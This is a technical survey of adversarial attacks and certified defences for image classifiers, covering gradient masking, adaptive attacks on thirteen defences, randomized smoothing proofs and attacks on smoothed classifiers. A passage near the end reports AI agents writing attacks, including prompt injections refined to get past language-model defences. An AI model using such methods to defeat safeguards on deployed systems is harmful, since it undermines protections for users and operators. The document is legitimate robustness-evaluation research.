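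| Network | ℓ∞ limit | No noise, PGD | PNI, PGD | PNI, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 100 classes | 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 100 classes | 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 1,000 classes | 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 1,000 classes | 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

Popovic and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network, limit and type of PNI. In every case, the noise appeared to help against ordinary PGD, but the noisy network did worse than the plain one once PGD used EOT. The noise had made the gradient less reliable, but it was still useful enough for PGD to beat the one-step attack on every noisy network, so the first warning sign never appeared.

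Popovic and colleagues relied on the original PNI paper for the other four signs and did not repeat those tests on their own ImageNet networks. That paper reported that the defence passed. PNI is the only defence they examined, but one counterexample is enough to show that passing the checklist does not rule out masking. They recommend adding an EOT attack to the checklist, but say that even this may miss some cases.

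### Thirteen defences with adaptive evaluations

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences whose designers tried adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But when they tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences, none of the reported results held up. Most of the defences were no more robust than the undefended or adversarially trained network they were built on.

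Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample isn't random. But they report on every defence they picked, and the designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked (those of the thirteenth didn't reply). "Nearly all" also slightly overstates how many of the thirteen papers included an adaptive evaluation, because in the case-by-case account two had none and a third had no explicit one.

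The attacks needed no new technique. The recurring advice is to keep the attack simple and add complications only when it fails. If the whole defence is differentiable, the attack should target all of it. If the defence has many parts, the attacker should find the one that matters. The generative classifier added four terms to get each class score, but only one varied much between classes, and attacking that term alone reduced accuracy to below 5%.

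The loss function often mattered more than the search method. The defence in *Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy* produced a score near 0 for its chosen class and about −200 for the others. The usual loss converts scores to probabilities through exponentials, and e⁻²⁰⁰ is too small for a standard 32-bit number, so the attack had almost no gradient to follow. The defence classified images by finding the nearest of several fixed points, one per class. Tramèr and colleagues instead minimised the distance to the point for a wrong class, which reduced accuracy to under 0.5% at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

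### Consistent loss functions

A loss that is easy to optimise can also be the wrong one for an attack. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, an attack may fail even if it finds the highest possible value.

A detector called *The Odds are Odd* illustrates the problem. It adds random noise δ to an image and checks whether the scores shift away from the predicted class. If z(x)ᵢ is the score for class i and y is the class the model predicts, the detector computes, for every other class i,

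E[z(x + δ)ᵢ − z(x + δ)_y] + (z(x)_y − z(x)ᵢ),

and rejects the image if the result is too high. The second part is the model's confidence before the noise. Ordinary PGD tries to make the model as confident as possible in a wrong class, which makes this part unusually large and sets off the detector. A perfect search would make things worse. The designers did test PGD with EOT, but EOT affects only the first part. This was another reused attack: it dealt with the randomness and kept the wrong goal.

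Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image from another class, x_t, and searched for a change to x that minimised

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖².

The detector has little basis for flagging an image whose scores match those of a normal image. Its designers had reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. It caught 17% of the images with matched scores, and none when EOT was added to the new loss.

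Attacks sometimes succeed even with an inconsistent loss. EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks, two of which use low-precision numbers. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities, knowing that this loss was inconsistent with the vote. For example, suppose there are two classes and the networks give the correct one probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90. The vote is wrong, although the average is 0.60. If the probabilities for another image are 0.02, 0.55 and 0.55, the vote is right, although the average is only 0.37. Minimizing the average would therefore favor the second image, which doesn't fool the vote. Even so, 100 steps of PGD on the average reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5%.

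### k-Winners-Take-All

k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) is an unusual case because its designers hid the gradient on purpose. The defence replaces the ReLU function in each layer with a rule that keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero:

φ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise.

With k = 1, the values (3.00, 2.99, 1.00) become (3.00, 0, 0). If a tiny change in the image raises the second value to 3.01, the output becomes (0, 3.01, 0), and the next layer receives a very different input. These switches happen throughout the network, so the loss jumps as the image changes.

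On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the designers reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for a k-WTA network with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. Their gradient attacks used 20 to 40 steps without restarts. Their black-box test used adversarial images built on a separately trained copy of the network. Tramèr and colleagues consider this transfer test weak because two networks with the same design can differ a lot internally.

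Tramèr and colleagues began with 400 steps of PGD. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial images only by luck. They then plotted the model's scores along a straight line away from an image and saw plateaus separated by jumps, all within a change of 0.1%. The gradient was correct on each plateau but gave no information about the jumps, where the prediction changes.

The attack therefore estimated the slope over a wider area. At each of 100 steps, it sampled 20,000 random changes with a standard deviation of 8/255 and averaged the results. (The paper's text describes an estimate from differences in the loss, but the printed formula averages gradients at the sampled points.) The attack takes about two million runs of the network per image. It reduced accuracy to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

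Adversarial training alone keeps about 47% accuracy at nearly the same perturbation limit, so adding k-WTA removed nearly all of the training's benefit. As with thermometer encoding, the network had trained against an attack that was too weak.

### The sparse Fourier transform defence

Tramèr and colleagues trace the failure of another of the thirteen defenses, the "robust sparse Fourier transform", to a missing test. They discuss no theorem, so their account does not support the idea that a mathematical guarantee failed to carry over to a real program, as the defense's name might suggest.

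The defence addresses ℓ0 attacks, which limit how many pixels change but not by how much. It keeps only the largest frequency components of each image, rebuilds the image from them and classifies the result. The designers created adversarial images for the classifier alone, passed them through the compression step and found that most no longer fooled the classifier. They didn't attack the compression step and the classifier together.

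Every part of the defence was differentiable, so Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing ℓ0 attack on the whole system. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 needed for an undefended model. The designers' claim of over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 changed pixels was also implausible, because changing 25 can be enough to make people read a digit differently.

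### AutoAttack and randomized models

Many of these failures came from too few steps, a badly chosen step size or an unsuitable loss. AutoAttack, the standard package of four attacks, prevents some of them by taking those choices away from the designer. Its settings are fixed, and its versions of PGD adjust their own step size. One of its losses is the difference of logits ratio,

−(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

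where z_y is the score for the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so a defence can't weaken the attack just by inflating its scores.

When Croce and Hein introduced the package in 2020, they ran it on more than 50 published models. According to *Auto-ART*, accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

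AutoAttack is a strong generic attack, not an adaptive one. Running it doesn't involve inspecting the defence, removing an unstable layer or replacing a misleading objective. *Auto-ART* describes a later attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models by separating two loss terms whose gradients were out of balance.

The standard version of AutoAttack makes randomized defences look too strong because it treats the model as a fixed function. Its gradient attacks follow the gradient from a single random draw, and its gradient-free attack may keep a change that improved the loss only because the random draw was different. The package has a separate mode for randomized models that applies EOT to its PGD attacks, but users have to know that they need it.

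Randomness can also make a defence look too weak. Suppose a randomised model gets an unaltered image wrong 5% of the time. An attack that tries 50 altered versions of the image and stops at the first mistake has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, chance of finding one, even if the alterations have no effect. Evaluators therefore have to run the model again on the final image, with fresh randomness, and report how often it fails. Smoothed classifiers need attacks designed for them for related reasons.

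### Can AI agents write adaptive attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need careful tuning to the defence. This conclusion combines two claims, that no fixed attack works on every defence and that a person has to do the tuning. The thirteen cases support the first claim, but the second depended on what software could do in 2020. Fu and colleagues note that Yao and colleagues had built a tool for generating adaptive attacks by 2021.

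In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the second claim with AI agents, language models that can write and run code and revise their work. They collected 51 implementations of image defences from published research code and 24 simpler versions from a teaching course. For each defence, an agent received the code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much each image could be altered, and had to return altered images that fooled the model. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy on the altered images was less than half its accuracy on the unaltered ones.

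The agents worked in four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on research code at the time, got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. It produced working one-step attacks for 13 and iterative attacks for 11, or about 21%. It never found the right fix when gradients were obfuscated in the final stage, and finding that fix is the skill that matters most for adaptive attacks. Other failures had little to do with attack design. For example, none of the models broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions it didn't have.

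Scores on *AutoAdvExBench* rose quickly. In the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences, while the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the teaching versions. These results are for models from 2025 or earlier, and agents have become much more capable since. Even a perfect attacker might not reach 100%, because some defences may be truly robust at the chosen perturbation limit. The scores also don't establish whether an individual defence is robust, since some implementations may be simplified or poorly tuned.

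More recently, in *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote algorithms for attacking language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, mostly by recombining parts of them. One algorithm succeeded every time against a model trained to resist prompt injection (instructions hidden in outside material to hijack a model), compared with 82% for the best earlier method. However, the agents had developed it on unrelated models, so it was a stronger generic attack, not one adapted to that model.

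*AutoDojo* (2026) comes closer to automating adaptive attacks by using a language model to refine prompt injections against each defence. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, five of the ten defences tested had stopped almost all of a fixed set of attacks. The refined attacks got through four of those five, all except Progent. These tests are not a direct guide to image classifiers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that security problems for language models are less clearly defined than the older problem of small changes to images.

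Agents can now automate some of the tuning that adaptive attacks once required from an expert, although they did not match human attackers on research defences in the 2025 tests. This automation makes weak evaluations harder to excuse, and *Claudini* proposes agent-written attacks as the minimum standard for testing a defence.

### Why passing a protocol proves nothing

An evaluation protocol is a set of searches for adversarial images, so it can refute a robustness claim but can't prove one. An adversarial image refutes the claim however the attacker found it, which is why the badly chosen loss was good enough against EMPIR. When every attack fails, they may all have missed an adversarial image. Adding more attacks makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

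Surviving many varied attacks is still evidence of robustness, and adversarial training has earned some trust this way. How much trust a defence deserves depends on how often the same tests have exposed weak defences before, and their record is poor. PNI reportedly passed the five-sign checklist, and most of the thirteen defences had passed adaptive tests chosen by their designers.

Attack results can be a poor measure of robustness when a defence alters only a model's scores. Fu and colleagues proposed such a defence as a replacement for AAA. Its reported margin jumps between two branches, so an attacker cannot rely on either lowering or raising it as a guide. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that adjusts the reported probabilities so that the gradient an attacker estimates from them points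 away from the useful direction. Both defences performed well in their designers' tests, which included adaptive attacks, and they may be useful against an attacker who can make only a limited number of queries.

But neither defence ever changes the predicted class, so the defended and undefended models have the same adversarial examples and true robust accuracy. An attack that uses only the predicted class works equally well on both, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge for their own defence.

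## The randomized smoothing certificate and its proof

In randomized smoothing, the base classifier votes on many noisy copies of an image. If someone alters the image slightly, the distribution of noisy copies barely changes, so the vote can shift only by a small amount, which the theorem bounds.

### From differential privacy to a tight bound

Several groups tried noise as a defence before anyone had a proof that it worked. Lecuyer and colleagues gave the first proof, under the name PixelDP. The "DP" stands for differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics about a database while revealing little about any one person in it. The publisher adds enough noise that changing one record barely changes the probability of any output. PixelDP applies the same mathematics to an image, treating the image as the database and its pixels as the records.

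*Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) restates their condition. Suppose each class has an average score between 0 and 1, and a permitted change to the image can at most multiply that score by eᵃ and then add b, where a and b are the privacy parameters. The top class's score, E₁, can then fall to (E₁ − b)/eᵃ at worst, while the runner-up's score, E₂, can rise to eᵃE₂ + b. The top class is certain to stay ahead if

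E₁ > e²ᵃ · E₂ + (1 + eᵃ) · b.

This argument produced the first certified classifier for ImageNet, but a and b describe the effect of Gaussian noise only crudely. With σ = 0.5 and a base classifier that gives the same answer on 99% of noisy copies, the standard privacy formula for Gaussian noise yields a radius of about 0.28. Bai Li and colleagues obtained a larger radius in 2018 using information theory. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues proved the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone, which is 1.16 in this example.

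### The theorem

The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise ε adds an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation σ to every value in the image. The base classifier f can be any function that returns a class, including a random one.

The theorem also uses Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, so Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(2.326) ≈ 0.99. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations.

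Suppose f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p_A, and returns each other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A is at least p_B. Then g(x + δ) = A for every change δ with ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If p_A is 0.80 and p_B is 0.10, for example, the two inverse values are 0.84 and −1.28, and R is 1.06σ. With only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A. Because Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula then shortens to

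R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. Gaussian noise can reach any point, so f returns A with probability 1 only if it returns A almost everywhere.

The number of pixels does not appear in the formula. A fixed ℓ2 budget allows a smaller change per pixel in a large image, but Cohen and colleagues argue that large images also tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image and cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to a quarter, so the larger image can stay recognisable at a σ that would obscure the smaller one.

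The noise is also far larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a 224 × 224 colour image typically has an ℓ2 length of about 194, while the certified radius is usually around 1.

### Proof for two classes

For a fixed change δ, the noisy copies of x and x + δ form identical clouds centred on x and x + δ, respectively. We know only that f returns A on at least a share p_A of the original cloud. The theorem holds if this guarantees that f returns A on more than half of the shifted cloud.

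The proof considers the worst possible f. Any two-class classifier divides the input space into a region where it returns A and a region where it returns B. The A region must contain a share p_A of the original cloud. The worst f is the one whose A region meets this requirement and contains as little of the shifted cloud as possible.

Some points are better for this purpose than others. At a point z, the density of the shifted cloud divided by the density of the original is

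exp( δᵀ(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ).

The ratio depends only on δᵀ(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. Points farthest from x in the direction opposite to δ have the lowest ratios, so they hold the least of the shifted cloud for a given share of the original. The worst A region therefore starts with those points and extends towards x + δ until it holds a share p_A of the original cloud. This region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, here perpendicular to δ.

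We still have to show that no other region contains less of the shifted cloud than the half-space. Let S be the half-space and T any other region with at least as much of the original cloud. If T leaves out part of S, it must include points outside S that hold at least as much of the original cloud as the missing part. Those points have higher ratios than the ones they replace, so they also hold at least as much of the shifted cloud. T therefore contains at least as much of the shifted cloud as S.

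The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, published by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson in 1933, which identifies the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart. An f that returns A on the original cloud and B on the shifted one is such a test. The smoothing theorem follows because even the best test does badly when the clouds overlap heavily.

The rest is arithmetic along a single line, the one from x to x + δ. Measured along it, the original cloud is an ordinary bell curve with its centre at 0 and standard deviation σ, so the boundary of S lies at σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The shifted cloud has its centre at ‖δ‖. Its share inside S is

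Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This is above one half exactly when the number inside the outer brackets is positive, which means ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the radius in the theorem.

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the boundary lies 1.163 from x. If an attacker moves the input by 1.0, the worst f still returns A on 63% of the noisy copies. At 1.163 the vote is tied, and at 1.5 A's share is 25%.

With more than two classes, the same argument also gives an upper bound on the runner-up class's probability. The worst-case f places that class in a half-space on the side towards x + δ, where its probability under noise centred at x + δ can be as high as Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). This upper bound equals the lower bound on the top class's probability when ‖δ‖ equals the full formula for R.

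### What "tight" means

The half-space in the proof is a possible base classifier. For any change to the input longer than R, some half-space classifier has exactly the stated vote shares, yet its smoothed version gives a different answer after the change. No proof can therefore guarantee a larger radius from the vote shares alone. Cohen and colleagues also show that the changes these shares can certify form exactly an ℓ2 ball, so Gaussian smoothing is naturally suited to ℓ2 distance.

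A particular smoothed classifier may still be robust well beyond R. Cohen and colleagues give two examples. In the first, f is a two-class linear classifier, so g gives the same answers as f, and R is the exact distance to the decision boundary. In the second, the input is a single number, σ = 1, and f returns B between −0.613 and 0.613 and A everywhere else. At x = 0, f returns A for 54% of noisy inputs, which certifies a radius of only 0.1. Moving x away from 0 in either direction increases that share, so g returns A everywhere.

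Further assumptions about f can give a different radius. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) derives one for base classifiers with a known limit on how fast their scores change. The 2019 theorem needs only the votes, but this radius requires that limit, which is NP-hard to compute exactly for a neural network. Estimates that take little compute can be very loose.

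### The same result as a speed limit

The last formula of the proof can also be read as a statement about slopes. Write p(x) for the share of noisy copies of x on which f returns a given class. Then for any two inputs,

| Φ⁻¹(p(x + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(p(x)) | ≤ ‖δ‖/σ.

The transformed score Φ⁻¹(p) is 1/σ-Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) uses this property to give a shorter proof of the theorem. When the input moves a distance ‖δ‖, the top class's transformed score can fall by at most ‖δ‖/σ and the runner-up's can rise by at most ‖δ‖/σ. The gap between them therefore cannot close until 2‖δ‖/σ equals Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), and solving for ‖δ‖ gives R.

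The limit itself comes from an identity known as Stein's lemma, which gives the gradient of the vote share as

∇p(x) = E[ ε · 1{f(x + ε) = A} ] / σ²,

where the indicator 1{…} is 1 when f returns A and 0 otherwise. Among all classifiers with vote share p, a half-space makes this gradient longest, with length φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the bell curve's density. Passing from p to Φ⁻¹(p) divides the slope by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), which leaves 1/σ.

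### PREDICT and CERTIFY

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a large neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. They give one procedure for classifying an input and another for certifying it.

PREDICT runs f on n noisy copies of x and counts the votes. It then computes the probability that flips of a fair coin would split the votes for the two leading classes at least as unevenly. If this probability is at most α, PREDICT returns the leading class, and otherwise it abstains. With α = 0.001 and 100 votes, all for two classes, it returns the leading class at 67 to 33 but abstains at 66 to 34. The chance that PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) is at most α.

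On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, PREDICT with 100 samples took 0.15 seconds per image, abstained on 12% of images and classified 65% correctly. With 10,000 samples it abstained on 1% and classified 69% correctly.

An attacker can make PREDICT abstain without leaving the certified radius. The theorem guarantees that A remains the most probable class under noise, but near the edge of the radius its lead may be so small that PREDICT usually abstains. If this matters, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which A keeps a margin over the other classes.

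CERTIFY returns a class and a radius:

1. Run f on n₀ noisy copies, usually 100, and note the most common class.
2. Run f on n fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the class's true vote share. The standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the value of p at which a count at least this high would have probability α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and R = σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

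CERTIFY uses separate batches because a class may lead in one batch partly by chance, and reusing the same votes to compute the radius could make it too large. If the small batch picks the wrong class, that class will almost always get less than half the votes in the larger batch, and CERTIFY abstains.

CERTIFY allows for the possibility that all the remaining votes go to a single rival class. Cohen and colleagues found that they mostly do, so this usually lowers the certified radius only slightly. But CERTIFY can't certify any radius when the leading class has less than half the vote, although the full formula would give 0.36σ for shares of 45% and 20%. Using the full formula on sampled votes requires bounds on many classes that all hold at once. The simple way to get them is to divide α by the number of classes, which on ImageNet turns 0.001 into 0.000001. Delattre and colleagues instead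 sort the classes into a few groups and divide α by the number of groups.

### A worked radius

Suppose σ = 0.5, α = 0.001, and 99,000 of 100,000 votes go to one class. The observed share is 0.9900, and the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.9890. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9890) is about 2.290,

R = 0.5 × 2.290 ≈ 1.145.

If the observed 99% were exact, the radius would be 1.163, so sampling uncertainty reduces it by less than 2%. With 990 votes out of 1,000, the share is the same but the radius drops to about 0.99.

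Now suppose all 100,000 votes agree. The bound is the value of p for which pⁿ = α, or 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993. The inverse normal CDF of this bound is 3.81, so R = 3.81σ ≈ 1.91. No image can get a larger radius with these settings, even if f returns the same class for every input. The maximum radius grows very slowly with the number of samples, from 2.46σ for 1,000 to 3.20σ for 10,000, 3.81σ for 100,000 and 4.35σ for a million.

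Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes far more samples. The second objection is weak for an image like the one in the example, where cutting α to 0.00001 with the same 100,000 samples only reduces the radius from 1.145 to about 1.138. The time that sampling already takes is a more serious problem. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for all 50,000 validation images at over 1,500 GPU-hours.

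Certification can take less computation if users accept a weaker guarantee. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace most of the sampling with a quick test calibrated on a set of clean images. At radius 0.14 on ImageNet, their method took one run of the model per prediction and approved 56% of images, while smoothing took 1,950 runs and approved 70%. However, their method guarantees only that wrongly approved inputs make up at most 5% of all future inputs on average, and gives no assurance about any particular input.

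### Certified accuracy since 2019

Training f in the usual way rarely works, because a network trained without heavy noise tends to misclassify noisy images. Cohen and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise to the training images, with the same σ they later used for certification. The table shows their results for a ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet images. Radius 0 means ordinary accuracy.

| σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
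|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise, so no single σ is best at every radius. The zeros come from the sampling ceiling, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.91 for σ = 0.50, and do not show that these classifiers fail at those distances. The paper's summary table mistakenly lists the 19% at radius 2.0 under σ = 0.50, which is impossible because that radius is above the ceiling. The appendix correctly gives σ = 1.00.

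These percentages are approximate because up to one certificate in a thousand could be false. Applying Cohen and colleagues' correction to the 49% figure gives 99% confidence that at least 48.2% of the 500 images were truly robust at radius 0.5.

Later gains came mostly from better base classifiers, with the theorem unchanged. Salman and colleagues reached 56% at radius 0.5 within months by training on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a network to represent an image similarly at different noise levels. Hedayatnia and colleagues remove the noise with a diffusion model before classifying, and they appear to have the highest ImageNet figures of 2025 and 2026.

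| ImageNet radius | Cohen and colleagues (2019) | Lei and colleagues (2025) | Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.0% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 51.2% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 40.0% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 32.6% | 40% |
| 2.5 | 15% | 25.0% | 38% |
| Images tested | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| Samples per image | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The improvement since 2019 is far too large to be due to chance. The ranking of the two recent methods is less certain, because the ten-point gap at radius 0.5 is only about twice its standard error.

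Progress on CIFAR-10 has been less even. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 61% of test images at radius 0.25, 43% at 0.5 and 22% at 1.0. Hedayatnia and colleagues report 62.8% at 0.5 and 46.6% at 1.0. Their figure at 1.0 is more than double that of Cohen and colleagues, but their figure at 0.5 is no better than the 63% that Salman and colleagues reached in 2019 with pre-training and unlabelled images.

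### Why hidden gradients make no difference

Neither the proof nor CERTIFY uses the gradients of f, so smoothing can certify a model that outsiders can query but not inspect, and hiding the gradients can't inflate the certificate.

PGD can miss adversarial examples when the base classifier has no useful gradient. Suppose the input is a single number x, and the base classifier f returns A when x ≤ 1 and B when x > 1. The gradient of f is zero everywhere except at the jump. If PGD starts at x = 0 with a perturbation limit of 1.5, it has no direction to follow, so it stays at 0 and finds no adversarial example, although every input between 1 and 1.5 is one.

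We now smooth f with σ = 0.5. At x = 0, the noise stays below 1 with probability Φ(2), or 97.7%, so the theorem gives R = 0.5 × 2 = 1.0, the exact distance to the jump. With 100,000 samples, CERTIFY would typically return about 0.99. The missing gradient, which made the attack greatly overestimate robustness, does not affect the certificate.

The same holds for a large network. A designer can enlarge the radii only by making f return the same class for more of the noisy copies, which makes g actually more robust.

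The smoothed vote share has a gradient even when f has none. In the one-number example, A's share at x = 0 falls at a rate of 0.108 per unit of distance, and Stein's lemma lets an attacker estimate this slope from the returned classes alone. An attacker who targets g can therefore follow a gradient that was unavailable to PGD on f.

### The premises

The guarantee for an actual program, as opposed to the ideal g, depends on more than the theorem. Written out as an argument, it has five premises:

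1. The base classifier and the noise distribution are the same at x and at every x + δ in the certified ball. The proof compares two clouds that differ only in their centres. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that σ may vary elsewhere, provided that it is constant inside the ball.
2. The noise samples are independent draws from N(0, σ²I). Both the bell curve in the proof and the vote count in CERTIFY rely on this.
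3. The lower bound on p_A is valid, except with probability α, and refers to all the noisy copies. A program that discards some copies and counts votes only among the rest breaks this premise. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, point out that a class with 90% of the remaining votes may have won only 9% of all the draws.
4. The computer adds the noise, runs f and evaluates Φ⁻¹ exactly as the mathematics prescribes, with no rounding error.
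5. The attacker's change has an ℓ2 length below R.

If all five conditions hold, g(x + δ) is the class that CERTIFY returned for x, except with probability at most α over the samples that CERTIFY drew. This guarantee applies even if the attacker knows the weights of f, σ and the whole procedure, and has unlimited computing power.

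## Attacking a smoothed classifier directly

Inside the certified radius, no attack can change the class that the ideal smoothed classifier g returns. The theorem doesn't determine whether g stays correct well beyond that radius or fails just outside it, but attacks on g can help answer that question. They also supply training examples and can expose mistakes in certification code. These attacks must be designed for g, because an image that fools the base classifier f often doesn't fool g. f may still classify most of the image's noisy copies correctly.

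### Two objectives that look alike

The attacker wants a change δ, within some ℓ2 limit, that makes the correct class y lose the vote. Votes are awkward to optimise because each noisy copy counts as either 0 or 1, so the gradient through any single vote is zero almost everywhere. Salman and colleagues therefore work with the network's probabilities. If F(z)_y is the probability that the network gives class y on input z, their attack, SmoothAdv, looks for the δ that maximises

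−log E[F(x + δ + ε)_y], with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

This is the loss of the averaged prediction. Another natural choice is the average of the losses:

E[−log F(x + δ + ε)_y].

The only difference is whether the logarithm comes after or before the averaging. To see why this matters, suppose there are two classes and an attacker compares two altered images, using two noisy copies of each.

| Correct-class probabilities | Votes for the correct class | Loss of the average | Average of the losses |
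|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 and 0.001 | 1 of 2 | 0.71 | 3.46 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0 of 2 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The image with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.3 is the better attack, since the correct class loses both votes. The loss of the average probability is higher for this image, at 1.20 against 0.71. The average of the losses is higher for the other image, because its copy with a probability of 0.001 has a loss of −log 0.001, or 6.91. That large loss doesn't make the attack better, since a misclassified copy counts as one vote however wrong the network is.

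The gradients have the same problem. With two classes, the gradient of the average loss weights each copy's margin (the correct class's score minus the other's, before conversion to probabilities) by 1 − F. For the copies at 0.98 and 0.001, the weights are 0.02 and 0.999, so the copy that is already misclassified gets about 50 times as much weight. SmoothAdv weights the margins by F(1 − F), which gives about 20 times as much weight to the copy that is still classified correctly.

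By Jensen's inequality, the average of the losses is never smaller than the loss of the average. The average of the losses is therefore suitable for training, because reducing it lowers the upper bound on the loss of the average. But an attacker who increases the average of the losses won't necessarily increase the loss of the average.

SmoothAdv's objective is also inexact, because it uses the network's probabilities where the smoothed classifier uses votes. If the network gives the correct class 0.6 and its only rival 0.4, the correct class counts as 1 in the vote but as 0.6 in SmoothAdv. An attacker can approximate the vote more closely by raising each probability to a power β and rescaling the results to sum to one. With β = 10, the 0.6 becomes 0.98. Salman and colleagues point out that a larger β also makes the objective harder to optimise, and they leave open whether it would improve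 the attack.

### How many noise draws the attack needs

Nobody can compute the average over all possible noise exactly, so SmoothAdv draws m noise vectors and uses

−log( (1/m) Σᵢ F(x + δ + εᵢ)_y ).

The attack averages the network's predicted probability over m random noise draws, differentiates the logarithm of that average through the network, and takes ordinary PGD steps. EOT also averages over random draws, but here the average has to go inside the logarithm. The gradient is slightly biased for any fixed m, because the expected logarithm of a sample average differs from the logarithm of the true mean. The bias disappears as m grows.

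Salman and colleagues ran 20 steps of this attack on the CIFAR-10 models of Cohen and colleagues, with m between 1 and 128. With one draw (m = 1), it did worse than plain PGD on the base classifier. It became stronger as m increased, but they saw no noticeable improvement beyond 128.

The poor result at m = 1 is expected because a single draw leaves nothing to average. The two objectives are then identical, and the attack uses only one noisy copy of the image. Using very few draws to save time can therefore make a smoothed classifier look more robust than it is. At m = 128, 20 steps take 2,560 forward and backward passes per image, still far less computation than the 100,000 forward passes of a standard certification.

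### The gradient-free estimator

Stein's lemma gives another way to estimate the gradient of the averaged probability:

(1/m) Σᵢ (εᵢ/σ²) · F(x + δ + εᵢ)_y.

Each noise vector is weighted by the probability the network gives the correct class when that noise is added to the input, so the sum points towards the noise that helped the correct class. The attacker moves the input in the opposite direction. This estimator is unbiased, and it saves memory because it doesn't differentiate the network. It also works with the actual votes instead of probabilities.

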